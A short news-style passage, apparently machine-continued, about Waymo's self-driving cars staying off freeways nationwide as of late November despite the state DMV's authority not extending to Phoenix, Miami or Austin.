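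The DMV has no authority outside the state, so Waymo could return to freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin earlier. But on 30 November Rivers reported that its cars were still off freeways nationwide, and there was no public sign of a return by early December.
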